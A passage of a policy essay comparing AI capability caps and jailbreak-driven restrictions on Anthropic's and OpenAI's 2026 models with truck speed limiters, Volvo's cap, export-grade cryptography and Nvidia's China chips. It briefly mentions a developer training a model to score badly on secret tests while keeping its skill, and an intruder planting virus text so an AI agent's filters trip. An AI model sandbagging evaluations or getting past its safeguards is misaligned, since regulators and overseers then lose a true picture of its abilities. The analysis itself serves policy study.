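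At the same time, Anthropic promised the government that it would give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a shared industry standard. It also began drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how hard they are to discover. Amazon's technique would presumably have scored low on added ability, since weaker models could do the same things.

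Fable's return therefore depended partly on stricter safeguards. The original safeguards still helped Anthropic somewhat, because it could not have offered Fable to the public without any, and the government did eventually let it return. Researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new filters and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That opinion may have helped to end the ban, although the old filters had not prevented it.

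Anthropic had set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless so that they would catch more of the dangerous ones. It says that Amazon's technique unlocked only requests within this safety margin. Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, yet it stayed on sale. A wider margin gives testers more blocks to bypass, and each bypass looks like a failure of the safeguards even when the unlocked skill is available elsewhere. A seller that expects regulators to treat these bypasses as failures might promise less, or quietly leave the skill out of training so that there is no filter to bypass.

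That would be a loss if the wide margin makes serious attacks harder, as Anthropic believes. Regulators still should not ignore jailbreaks in capped products. A seller uses the cap to justify selling a dangerous model to the public, so regulators have good reason to check whether the cap works. The severity scale would help because it rates a jailbreak by what an attacker gains rather than by whether anybody has broken a rule.

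Customers went 19 days without Fable 5. Other Claude models stayed available, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that switching might require companies to recheck their contracts, data rules and testing procedures. They also had to find every internal tool that called Fable, including those that automatically moved to the newest model. Access returned later for customers who used Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

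McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, quotes the founder of a software company: "A frontier model can now go dark on a government's word." The founder advised buyers to include a second model in their plans. That advice hurts Anthropic even if the government never intervenes again, because a customer with a working substitute can leave more easily. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that similar restrictions could return and harm its reputation with customers, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

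### OpenAI and the secret threshold

OpenAI soon met similar resistance. On 26 June, at the administration's request, it said it would release its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to a small group of customers whose names it had shared with the government. The release was limited even though OpenAI had given Sol its most extensive safeguards yet and had used 700,000 hours of chip time to attack them (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). OpenAI had also judged that Sol fell short of its own "critical" level for hacking, because in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one.

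OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, after further government testing, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Terra and Luna, the weaker and cheaper models in the same family, went on general sale the same day, so being weaker did not get them to the wider market any earlier. It isn't clear whether the government wanted them held back or OpenAI preferred to launch all three together. A White House official denied that the company had needed permission and said that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

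Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, had already called the government's approach "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the voluntary route. A company that cooperates may avoid an order like the one Anthropic received. That is a kind of reward, but the company gets it for giving officials access and time, whether or not it limits the model.

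President Trump created the voluntary route in an executive order signed on 2 June, ten days before the action against Anthropic. The order bases its threshold on a model's abilities, unlike the state laws and the EU's compute threshold. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, explain that agencies must develop classified tests of hacking skill and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release, with selected partners getting the model before the public. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

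A developer could benefit from a cap here. If a model would score just above the line, the company might avoid a month's delay by weakening the model's hacking skills, much as a smaller battery spared DJI's Japanese customers some paperwork. A model that earned $10 million a day would bring in $300 million over those 30 days, and most customers would never miss the hacking skills.

Developers can't design to this threshold with any confidence, though, because they can't see it. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it did not disclose the document or the measures used in testing (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It is sensible to keep the test questions secret,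 since a developer could train a model to do badly on them while leaving its real skill intact. Publishing the threshold and the kinds of skill that count would reveal much less.

Whether regulators reward a limited product also depends heavily on whether they test the underlying model or the product as sold. If they test the model with its filters off, Fable 5 scores the same as Mythos 5, and a developer can get below a regulatory threshold only by limiting the model's abilities in training. If they test the product, a filter might be enough, but each new jailbreak could put the product back over the threshold. The June order treated Fable as though its filters made little difference.

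## What speed limiters show

An inspector can check whether a truck has a working speed limiter in about five minutes by reading the setting from the engine's computer, but nobody can check an AI model's filters that easily. Vehicles have also been capped for much longer than AI has. Many trucking companies chose to limit their own trucks, while many self-employed drivers fought the same limit. Volvo imposed a limit on every customer, and other carmakers charge extra to raise theirs.

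### Why trucking companies limit their own trucks

On a modern truck, the limiter is a setting in the engine's software. A sensor counts the turns of the gearbox's output shaft, typically at 16 pulses per turn, and the engine computer calculates road speed from the pulse rate, axle ratio and tyre size. With an axle ratio of 3 and tyres 3.1 metres around, a truck at 65 mph (105 km/h) produces about 450 pulses a second. At the set speed, the computer limits fuel so that the engine can't push the truck any faster. It doesn't brake, so a truck can still exceed the limit downhill.

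*Research on the Safety Impacts of Speed Limiter Device Installations* (Hanowski, Bergoffen and colleagues, 2012), a study for the US government, reports that nearly all heavy trucks built in North America since the 1995 model year have a speed limiter, which the owner can switch on for almost nothing. No federal law required companies to use limiters, but surveys from around 2007 found that 60% to 63% of trucking companies did. In one survey, those companies owned 77% of the trucks.

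Their main reason was money. Air resistance rises steeply with speed, so a slower truck burns less fuel per mile. In a small industry survey, 76% of respondents said limiters had saved fuel, 56% said they had reduced crashes, and 44% said they had reduced tyre wear. A Canadian government study estimated that running a truck at 105 km/h cost 2% less overall than at 113 km/h, and 9.5% less than at 121 km/h.

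A company with thousands of trucks can also expect crashes every year and pays for them through repairs, lawsuits and insurance. But most people killed in American crashes involving large trucks are in other vehicles or on foot, so strangers get much of the safety benefit. Trucking companies provide that benefit largely because limiting speed also cuts their fuel bills.

### The evidence on crashes

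Hanowski's team collected crash records for 2007 to 2009 from 20 American trucking companies, some with limiters and some without. The records covered 15,866 crashes and 138,075 truck-years (one truck-year is one truck in service for one year).

A limiter can't prevent a scrape in a depot, so reviewers picked out the crashes that a limiter might have prevented or made less severe, such as a truck running into the back of another vehicle on a fast highway. The reviewers didn't know which companies used limiters. About 15% of the crashes qualified.

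| Crashes per 100 trucks per year, averaged across fleets and years | With limiters | Without limiters |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes that a limiter might have affected | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| All crashes | 11.2 | 9.1 |

The difference is statistically significant for crashes that a limiter might have affected, but not for all crashes. In a further analysis that allowed for differences between companies, fleets without limiters had an estimated 1.94 times as many of the relevant crashes, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 1.07 to 3.49.

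Hanowski and colleagues found the result for all crashes reassuring. They argued that the companies with limiters should have had fewer crashes of every kind if those companies had simply been more careful.

That is a good reply to one objection, but another remains. The team had no mileage figures, so it couldn't adjust for how far each fleet drove on fast roads. Whether or not it uses limiters, a fleet that spends more time on highways will have more highway crashes and perhaps fewer in depots and on city streets, which is roughly the pattern in the table.

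Limiters probably make crashes less severe, since the energy of a crash rises with the square of speed. A truck carries about 14% less energy at 65 mph than at 70 mph. It is much less certain that limiters halve the number of highway crashes.

### Why owner-drivers object

Many American truck drivers are paid by the mile, so a slower truck can reduce their income. A company may accept a limit that an owner-driver won't.

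Suppose a truck earns $2 a mile and runs for 11 hours a day, the most that US rules generally allow. Diesel costs $4 a gallon, and the truck gets 6 miles to the gallon at 70 mph and 6.5 at 65 mph. At 70 mph it covers 770 miles and earns $1,027 after fuel. At 65 mph it covers 715 miles and earns $990. The slower truck costs less per mile, but an owner-driver who can always find another load earns $37 a day less with it.

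Now suppose a company owns the truck and pays its driver 60 cents a mile. The driver covers 55 fewer miles a day and loses $33 in pay, so the company loses only about $4. If the limiter saves the company more than that in tyres, repairs and crashes, the company gains overall. The driver bears most of the cost but doesn't choose the setting.

In a 2007 survey by the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), more than 80% of the drivers who replied said they would rather work for a company that didn't require a limiter. Many of those who had one saw it as something they accepted in exchange for better pay and benefits. More than 80% also admitted to exceeding the posted limit on roads where it was lower than their limiter's setting. A limiter set at 65 mph doesn't prevent speeding on a 45 mph road, where a driver who is behind schedule may try to make up time.

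The association objects on safety grounds as well as pay, arguing that trucks moving more slowly than the cars around them cause more overtaking and more collisions. The evidence on this is mixed. In computer simulations of a Toronto freeway, limiting trucks to 105 km/h improved safety by 16% on average, though safety improved in only 21 of 30 runs. Other simulations in the same research showed that limiters could reduce safety in heavy traffic near ramps, where vehicles had less room to change lanes.

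### Compulsory limiters

The European Union made limiters compulsory for trucks above 12 tonnes in 1992, with a maximum of 90 km/h, and later extended the requirement to those above 3.5 tonnes. A company there doesn't lose deliveries to faster competitors, because they have to accept the same limit.

In Britain, the crash rate of limited trucks fell by 26% between 1993 and 2005, but officials said other changes may have contributed. According to Hanowski and colleagues, an EU official confirmed that nobody had studied the safety effect across the union. The rule has also lasted despite the annoyance of one limited truck taking a long time to overtake another. Sweden responded by restricting overtaking by trucks on some roads.

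Making a limiter compulsory gives more people a reason to disable it. Australia has required limiters on new heavy trucks since the early 1990s, and its transport commission estimated in 2006 that 10% to 30% of them had been tampered with. American manufacturers, whose customers had mostly chosen to use the feature, said tampering was uncommon.

In the United States, the push for a law came partly from companies that already limited their trucks. The American Trucking Associations, Schneider National and nine other carriers petitioned for one, and in 2016 two federal road-safety agencies proposed limiters on vehicles above 26,000 pounds. The agencies considered maximum speeds of 60, 65 and 68 mph and estimated that a 65 mph limit would save 63 to 214 lives a year, along with $848 million in fuel and emissions.

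The large carriers may well have wanted safer roads, but a law would also have slowed their smaller rivals. The agencies expected that it could put some owner-drivers at a disadvantage. When the government revived the idea in 2022, it received 15,638 comments. More than 15,000 included objections, and about 300 expressed some support.

The agencies dropped the proposal in July 2025. FMCSA and NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations* (2025) says the safety case was not clear or compelling enough. The agencies had never estimated how many crashes limiters would prevent or cause, only how much less severe crashes would be. They thought automatic emergency braking might prevent some of the same crashes. They also worried about drivers' pay, delays to other traffic and overriding the states' power to set speed limits.

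They also pointed out that operators could still use limiters voluntarily, and many did. But the companies that save money by limiting their trucks had the least need for a law. Without one, the trucks most likely to stay unlimited are those whose owners gain from faster driving.

### Volvo's cap

Volvo's customers didn't spend enough on fuel to make them ask for a speed limiter. In 2019 the company announced that it would limit all its new cars to 180 km/h (112 mph) from the 2021 model year. Its models previously had top speeds of 190 to 250 km/h, according to Autocar India's *Volvo starts introducing 180kph speed limit in its cars*.

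Volvo Cars' *Every Volvo model now comes with a 180kph speed limit* (2020) explains that above certain speeds, in-car safety technology and good road design can no longer prevent severe injuries. The company also wanted the limit to draw attention to the dangers of speeding. It said it had an obligation to act "even if this means losing potential customers".

Auto Express' *Volvo limits new cars to 112mph top speed* reported that Volvo chose 180 km/h to balance safety against buyers' attitudes, so as not to lose many customers. The choice also kept the safety benefit modest. The cap can prevent only the most extreme speeding, because 180 km/h is far above the legal limit on most of the world's roads. A car at that speed has nearly twice as much kinetic energy as one at 130 km/h, the recommended maximum on German motorways without a speed limit.

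But Motor1's *Tuners Have Already Fiddled With Volvo's 112-MPH Top Speed Limiter* reported that some customers had threatened to cancel their orders over the limiter, and that the German tuning company Heico Sportiv had found a way to raise the limit by 30 to 70 km/h with software, enough to restore the cars' earlier top speeds.

Volvo's sales show no clear loss of customers. It sold 642,253 cars worldwide in 2018 and 705,452 in 2019, the last full year before the speed cap. Sales reached a record 763,389 in 2024, according to Volvo Car Austria's *Volvo mit weltweitem Absatzrekord im Jahr 2024* (2025), then fell to 710,042 in 2025. Volvo attributed a further decline that winter to pricing, competition and American regulation.

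Germany is a better test, because drivers there can legally exceed 180 km/h on long stretches of motorway. Volvo's German registrations fell from 53,357 in 2019 to 47,194 in 2020, but 2020 was the first year of the pandemic, and Volvo Car Germany's *Volvo im Jahr 2020 besser als der Gesamtmarkt* (2021) reported that the company's market share rose. Registrations were only 44,739 in 2023, but Volvo Car Germany's *Mehr als 62.000 Neuzulassungen* (2025) reported 62,326 for 2024, a record for Volvo in Germany.

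These figures rule out a collapse in sales but not a small loss. If the cap had driven away one German buyer in 20, Volvo would have lost about 2,700 sales a year at its 2019 level, or 0.4% of its sales worldwide. New models, the pandemic and the shift to electric cars had much larger effects. The figures also don't show that the cap attracted anyone. Nearly two-thirds of the cars Volvo registered in Germany in 2024 were electric or plug-in hybrids, which is a more likely reason for the record than a lower top speed.

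Few competitors copied Volvo. Renault announced in 2021 that it would apply the same limit to its Renault and Dacia cars, but BMW, Audi and Mercedes-Benz kept selling faster ones. The growth of electric cars has made the cap less of a disadvantage, because driving fast drains a battery quickly and many ordinary electric models have a top speed of 160 to 180 km/h anyway.

The cap was still in place in 2026. Volvo's specifications for the new EX60 list a version with 503 horsepower and a top speed of 180 km/h. Volvo seems able to keep the limit indefinitely, though partly because few customers would notice if it disappeared.

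### The German limit that became an upgrade

BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Audi have a looser limit. Since the late 1980s, they have electronically limited most of their fast cars to 250 km/h under an informal understanding that Porsche never joined. People usually explain the cap as an attempt to prevent a legal speed limit on German motorways. If that explanation is right, the attempt worked, since Germany still has no general motorway limit.

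The understanding didn't stop the companies from selling faster cars. Carlist.my's *'180kmh' Is Volvo's Magic Number. But Why Bother?* notes that a buyer could have the limiter removed before collecting the car. BMW's M Driver's Package, for example, raises the top speed of an M3 to 290 km/h and includes a driving course. It has cost about $2,500 in the United States, where no public road allows speeds close to that.

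The standard M3 is close to a damaged good, like Intel's processor with part of its circuitry switched off. Its engine can already exceed 250 km/h, so raising the limit costs BMW little beyond the driving course that comes with the upgrade. The cap began as a political concession, but it now helps BMW charge enthusiasts more.

AI companies could also charge more for restricted-access versions with fewer limits. BMW's driving course is a mild form of vetting, and OpenAI already charges approved security firms twice its ordinary rate for a model with fewer cyber restrictions. A company that earns money from removing a cap has a reason to keep the cap in place for everyone else, but also to approve as many paying customers as it can. Anthropic has so far avoided this incentive by charging the same for Mythos as for Fable.

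### Limits that drivers can override

Volvo's cap is the same on every road, while intelligent speed assistance follows the local speed limit, using digital maps, a camera that reads signs, or both. The European Union has required it in all new cars since July 2024. Carmakers can choose a system that sounds a warning, vibrates, makes the accelerator pedal push back or slows the car. Drivers can override it with the accelerator or switch it off until they next start the car.

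In a Swedish trial of earlier systems, drivers broke the speed limit less often without taking longer to complete their journeys, and the researchers projected 20% fewer crashes if every car had the technology. Another estimate was that a system enforcing changing speed limits would cut injury crashes by 36% and fatal crashes by 58%.

Those projections are for cars whose drivers leave the system on. If half of drivers switched it off, a 20% reduction would shrink to about 10%, and probably less, because the people who most want to speed have the strongest reason to switch it off.

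A French trial came closest to measuring demand. Drivers liked the idea of the technology, but fewer than a third wanted it in their own car. This would make sense if people value it mainly for slowing other drivers down. When researchers tested speed-limiting cars in the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, half of the drivers said they would accept a law requiring the technology. Some people who wouldn't choose a limit for themselves may accept one that also applies to others.

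Regulators may be less willing to allow an override when software does the driving. InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion* reports that Sweden urged the EU not to approve Tesla's supervised self-driving system across the bloc unless Tesla stopped letting it exceed posted limits. A human driver can answer for speeding as usual, but Tesla would be selling a system that speeds when its owner asks it to.

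### From vehicles to AI

Volvo's experience suggests that customers will accept losing an ability they hardly ever use, and most businesses hardly ever need an AI that can hack. A cap on general ability is more like a slower truck for a driver paid by the mile, because businesses would notice the loss throughout the working day.

A narrow cap on an AI's abilities could do more good than Volvo's 180 km/h speed cap. Few Volvo owners ever drove faster than that, so the cap changed few journeys and could prevent only a small share of deaths. Few AI customers want help breaking into computers either, but some of those who do could each harm thousands of people, so a rarely used ability can account for a large part of the danger.

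Trucking companies are a good precedent only for AI limits that save the buyer money. A cap on how long an agent can run, or how many tokens it can use, reduces the bill and also limits how much damage the agent can do before somebody checks on it. An employer might happily set such a cap even if the staff who use the agent found it irritating, much as trucking companies limit the speed of their trucks when drivers would prefer no limit. A filter that blocks hacking requests doesn't save the employer a comparable amount of money.

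AI companies have one advantage over truck makers in enforcing a cap. A truck's owner has the engine computer and can pay somebody to change the setting, whereas a customer who uses Fable over the internet never has a copy of the model. Developers who release their models' weights give up this advantage, because their users can remove the cap, as Heico Sportiv did on Volvos.

AI capability is harder to measure than a truck's speed, though. Speed is a single number that means the same thing for every truck, and engineers know how crash energy rises with it. An AI model has many abilities, a test captures only some of them, and nobody can say how much safer a model with a 10% lower score would be.

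The biggest difference is how fast the alternatives improve. A truck limited to 65 mph in 2009 is hardly any further behind its rivals today, because roads and speed limits have barely changed. A fixed limit on AI would become a disadvantage much sooner. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 came out less than three months after Fable 5 and clearly outscored it on Terminal-Bench, so a developer that had promised in June never to sell anything more capable than Fable 5 would have been well behind by September. It could keep its customers by raising the limit every few months, but the limit would then no longer hold the danger at the level it had promised.

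## What export-grade cryptography shows

American companies sold software with deliberately weakened encryption abroad throughout the 1990s. In 1992 the US government set a limit on how strong the encryption in ordinary software could be if companies wanted to export it with little paperwork. The limit did not change as computers got faster, and by January 1997 a graduate student could break that encryption in three and a half hours.

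Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The limit on exported encryption kept foreigners' messages within reach of American intelligence agencies, which the government said made the public safer. The customers who bought the weakened software got none of that safety, and thieves could also read their messages more easily. It is hard to think of a capability cap that offers its buyer less, yet foreign customers bought a great deal of this software.

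### What 40 bits meant

Each bit of a key is 0 or 1, so a 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. An attacker with no better method can try them one by one and will on average find the right key halfway through. Each extra bit doubles the work. Crowell (1997), in *Prepared Statement of William P. Crowell, Deputy Director, National Security Agency*, gave Congress estimates for 250 workstations that together tested 100 billion keys an hour.

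| Key length | Possible keys | Average time to find one |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 5.5 hours |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 41 years |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | 11,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 13 trillion times the age of the universe |

The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a report to the US government, describes the rules. The State Department classed strong encryption as a munition. It had no deadline for deciding on a licence, and courts could not review its decisions. Mass-market software fell under the Commerce Department's lighter rules if it used 40-bit keys with either of two approved ciphers. Checking this was about as easy as checking a truck's speed limiter, since the company encrypted some test data with a key the State Department had sent and returned the result.

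The export rules also limited RSA keys to 512 bits. When a browser connected to a secure website, it typically used RSA, a public-key method, to agree on a secret key with the server, and the two then encrypted everything else with that secret key. RSA keys have to be longer than secret keys because breaking RSA means finding the factors of a very large number, and mathematicians know much faster ways to do that than trying every possibility.

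The council could find no analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. Software made only for banking could use encryption of any strength, because the government thought the world's financial system was worth protecting. American companies could also usually get a licence for their own foreign offices. These exceptions worked much like today's restricted-access versions of AI models.

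### The public breaks

In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, recovered a 40-bit key that Netscape's browser had used to protect an order form. It took him eight days on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The following January a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days on one $83,000 graphics computer, which could have tried every key in 15 days.

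A year later, RSA Data Security offered prizes for breaking keys of various lengths. In *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*, Goldberg (1997) reported finding the 40-bit key with about 250 idle machines at the University of California, Berkeley. He pointed out that students and employees at many large institutions had access to as much computing power.

Crowell called such contests a distraction. His table showed that the police could not rely on brute force, because a modest increase in key length would put a message beyond their reach. He was right about that, but the same table showed that a 40-bit key gave its owner little protection. Longer keys were also less safe than the results from 250 workstations suggested. In 1999 the volunteers of distributed.net and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, together broke a 56-bit key in 23 hours, according to Trei, who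 had helped design the contests.

The council estimated that computing power doubled every 18 months, which makes searching for a key about 1,000 times faster every 15 years. The government would have had to raise its limit on key length by about ten bits every 15 years to keep exported messages equally hard to read.

### Two versions of the same program

Netscape offered its browser as a free download and in a box. The download had 40-bit encryption because people in other countries could get it too, while the boxed version, for the United States and Canada, supported encryption of 128 bits or more. Americans could legally use either, but far more of them had the download because it was easier to get, so they also had the weak encryption.

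Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module that American customers could replace, though the council expected that many wouldn't. Writing a second version was fairly cheap, but a company then had to market, distribute and support both. About half of the industry's sales were abroad, so many companies sold everyone the version they could export. As a result, a limit meant for foreigners also affected millions of Americans. An AI company makes a similar choice when it gives every customer the same filters because vetting them is too expensive.

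Lotus, which IBM had bought in 1995, tried a cleverer approach with Notes, its program for email and shared documents. Ray Ozzie, who led the development of Notes, said, "Our customers have basically lost confidence in 40-bit cryptography," according to an Associated Press story reposted in *Crippled Notes export encryption* (Pugh, 1996). *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (IEEE, 1996) reported that customers had warned Lotus it could no longer call Notes secure.

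In January 1996 Lotus announced a deal with the US government covering the international edition of Notes, and Kaufman (1996) posted the company's explanation in *Re*. The software would pick a random 64-bit key for each message, encrypt 24 of those bits so that only the government could read them, and attach the result to the message. The government could recover the 24 bits and search for the other 40, while everyone else would have to search all 64, which is about 17 million times as much work.

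To stop users from removing the government's part, the recipient's copy of Notes checked for it and would not open a message without it. Lotus admitted that software alone could not completely prevent tampering. Someone who modified the program at both ends could still get around the check.

This was an improvement for most users, because a thief now had to break a 64-bit key and the US government could read no more than before. But it also made clear that the limit was there to give the government access. The security writer Simson Garfinkel doubted that foreign companies would like it, since they did not want the US government spying on them.

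The reaction in Sweden came nearly two years later. Metzger (1997), in *RISKS 19.52*, forwarded a translation of a report in the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet. Notes had 400,000 to 500,000 Swedish users, including the 349 members of parliament and 15,000 employees of the tax agency. The defence department's head of data security hadn't known about the arrangement. About 60 companies answered a survey by a Swedish business group and firmly opposed leaving keys with the United States. The security chief of SKF, a bearing maker, worried about crooks inside the American agencies.

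Ozzie had described Lotus's scheme to a packed conference hall, and Anthropic had disclosed its hidden limit on AI development in Fable 5's system card. In both cases, the people affected still learned about the limit from somebody else, so it looked like a secret.

### The government's case

Intelligence officials accepted that encryption would eventually spread and that they would be able to read less, but they thought a delay of some years was worth having. In *excerpt from William P. Crowell* (1997), Crowell testified that reading foreign communications had helped to shorten world wars and prevent regional ones. The licensing process also let officials learn how new products worked before they went on sale.

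There is decent evidence that the limit slowed the use of encryption. The council found that it had done so around the world, because American companies dominated the software market and few foreign ones built encryption into general-purpose programs. Lotus, which opposed the controls, conceded that they had succeeded by one important measure, since most communications were still unencrypted.

But most Americans didn't encrypt their messages either, though no law stopped them. The council thought that a general lack of interest in security partly explained the low use abroad. The export rules had also weakened the software that Americans used, though, so nobody can say how much of the delay the government caused.

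Critics often said that anyone could download strong encryption for free. Crowell replied that serious users wanted a supplier they could trust and someone to call when the software failed. He also argued that a strong cipher was only a small part of security, because people needed a reliable way to issue keys and check whose they were. Both points were sound for ordinary businesses but weaker for the people the government most wanted to eavesdrop on. The council noted that major powers already used their own strong encryption.

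### Foreign competitors

The industry said the controls lost it customers and achieved nothing. CCIA, a trade association, argued that the controls harmed both business and national security by encouraging foreign competitors.

Nobody could reliably estimate the losses. The council's estimates of the affected market ran from several hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions. One trade group cited $160 million in known losses for 1993, less than 0.1 per cent of American information technology sales that year. That figure was surely too low, because customers who never approached an American seller left no record. The high estimates counted entire computer systems whose buyers might have cared little about encryption.

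People bought Notes to work together, not to encrypt things, although the council thought the product would have failed without encryption. Foreign customers knew that American products had weak encryption but bought them for their other features. Customers accepted Fable 5's filters for much the same reason.

According to a footnote in the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), buyers comparing two products that differed only in their encryption always saw the stronger one as the normal product and the weaker one as inferior, rather than seeing the stronger encryption as a bonus. Buyers may see capped AI models the same way if a company offers them alongside uncapped ones.

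*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 22% more than at the end of 1997. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than the 56-bit standard. Some foreign companies advertised that American products were weak and came with red tape.

Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, partly paid for that study, and a count of products doesn't measure how many people used them. The council had looked at the brochures for some earlier foreign products and found serious faults, such as a British program that accepted a single-character password. But buyers couldn't easily judge quality. A government study cited by Hoffman and colleagues found that customers sometimes chose a foreign product because it was labeled as having a stronger cipher, even if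 it was less secure than advertised.

Brokat, a German company, is better evidence because its customers left the American product. German banks couldn't get strong encryption in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, so Brokat sold it to them. Within about four years it had half of the European market for internet banking software. By then encryption brought in a tenth of its revenue at most, because it had used the missing feature to win customers and then sold them other things. An AI company that caps a skill should perhaps worry less about losing revenue from that skill than about losing its customers' other business to a competitor that offers it.

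### How the limit ended

In 1996 the council recommended that the government relax but not abolish the controls, and let companies freely export the 56-bit standard. At first the government let companies export 56-bit encryption, starting at the end of that year, only if they promised to build in key recovery within two years. Most computer companies refused, according to The Independent's *Security fears give hackers an easy ride in US*.

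According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the government dropped that condition in 1998. In September 1999 it announced that it would allow keys of any length. It also stopped requiring a licence for foreigners in the United States to work on encryption for American companies. The June 2026 order on Claude again applied export law to foreigners inside the country.

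The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) set out the final rules, which took effect on 14 January 2000. After a technical review, companies could sell encryption of any strength to foreign individuals and businesses, and ordinary retail products to foreign governments too. Sales to seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism remained banned.

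Trei believes the public contests helped to loosen the export controls. Lawsuits may also have helped, since a federal appeals court had ruled in May 1999 that some of the restrictions violated free speech. No one has shown that foreign competition was decisive. That competition continued after the controls ended. *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey* (Schneier, 2016) found 619 organisations selling encryption products, two-thirds of them outside the United States.

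### The weak modes left behind

Many servers kept the old export settings long after anyone needed them, so that they would still work with old browsers. In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK that used those settings against people with modern software.

Suppose an attacker controls the network between a browser and a bank, perhaps in a café. When the browser requests a strong connection, the attacker changes the request to one for export-grade RSA. A server that still supports the old mode replies with a 512-bit key. The browser should reject a key it didn't request, but a bug made several popular browsers accept it. By 2015 an attacker could factor such a key in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing. Many servers used the same export key until they were restarted, so factoring one key could expose many visitors.

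Censys' *The FREAK Attack* reports that 36.7% of secure web servers with certificates that browsers trusted accepted these keys at first, as did 9.6% of those at the million most popular domain names. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Attack of the week* (2015) that most of the vulnerable servers with trusted certificates appeared to belong to content delivery networks such as Akamai, which host pages for other companies. A few companies could therefore fix a large part of the problem, and the share of trusted servers at risk soon fell to 6.5%. These figures don't measure how many people were attacked.

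Logjam, which researchers disclosed that May, exploited a flaw in the connection protocol itself and targeted a different way of agreeing on keys, called Diffie–Hellman. Many servers used the same 512-bit prime number, so an attacker could do one long calculation for that prime and then break individual connections quickly. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* found that the attack worked against 8.4% of secure sites among the top million domains and 3.4% of all servers with trusted certificates.

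Softpedia's *Strong SSL TLS Ciphers Downgraded to Use Weak Crypto Key* reported that the vulnerable sites included those of the White House, the FBI and the National Security Agency. Bhargavan, who discovered FREAK, warned other researchers that obsolete cryptography can harm people decades later.

AI fallback also keeps a weaker mode inside a product, which an outsider might learn to trigger. For example, an intruder could fill a file with text about viruses, hoping that a company's AI agent would read it and set off the filters. If that worked, the agent would continue with a weaker model or stop. That would be a nuisance rather than a break-in, but it would matter if the agent's job was to catch intruders.

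### Whom the cap endangered

Weak encryption made its users less safe. The cap increased a Swedish company's expected losses in 1997, so L (the loss that a cap saves the buyer) was negative in the formula for that company's choice.

An AI model that won't design a biological virus leaves its customers no less secure, so most buyers would probably resent such a cap less than they resented export-grade encryption. The exception is a security team that needs an AI's hacking skills to find its own weaknesses. For that team, a cap on those skills works much like a 40-bit key, protecting strangers by leaving the customer easier to attack. AI companies have sensibly given vetted access to such customers first.

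### Nvidia's chips for China

Since 2022, US export rules have again led companies to make weaker products for sale abroad, this time the chips that train and run AI. The first rule, in October 2022, covered chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker, responded with the A800, a version of its A100 with the link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, a similar version of the newer H100, followed in 2023.

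Slower links matter most when thousands of chips train one model together, but engineering can make up for some of the loss. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and wrote software that wasted less time moving data between them. By the time it published V3 in December 2024, the government had already banned the H800 under an October 2023 rule that based its limits on computing power instead of link speed.

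Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new rule. It scored 2,368 on the government's measure of processing performance, just under the limit of 2,400. DJI had similarly built a 249-gram drone to stay under a 250-gram threshold. The H20 had about 15% of the H100's computing power for training but faster memory, so it still ran trained models well.

Chinese companies bought the reduced chips in large numbers while they couldn't legally get better ones. Nvidia's sales in China and Hong Kong, which also include other products, reached $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025. A reduced chip makes work slower and more expensive but doesn't endanger its owner as a weak key does, so it is closer to a general cap on AI ability, and customers accepted it.

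The cap did not protect Nvidia from further restrictions. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly on chips it could no longer sell. In August the government agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue.

By then Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in the chip, which the company denied building, and had discouraged local firms from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025. The Swedish reaction to Notes was similar, although Lotus really had given the American government part of the key.

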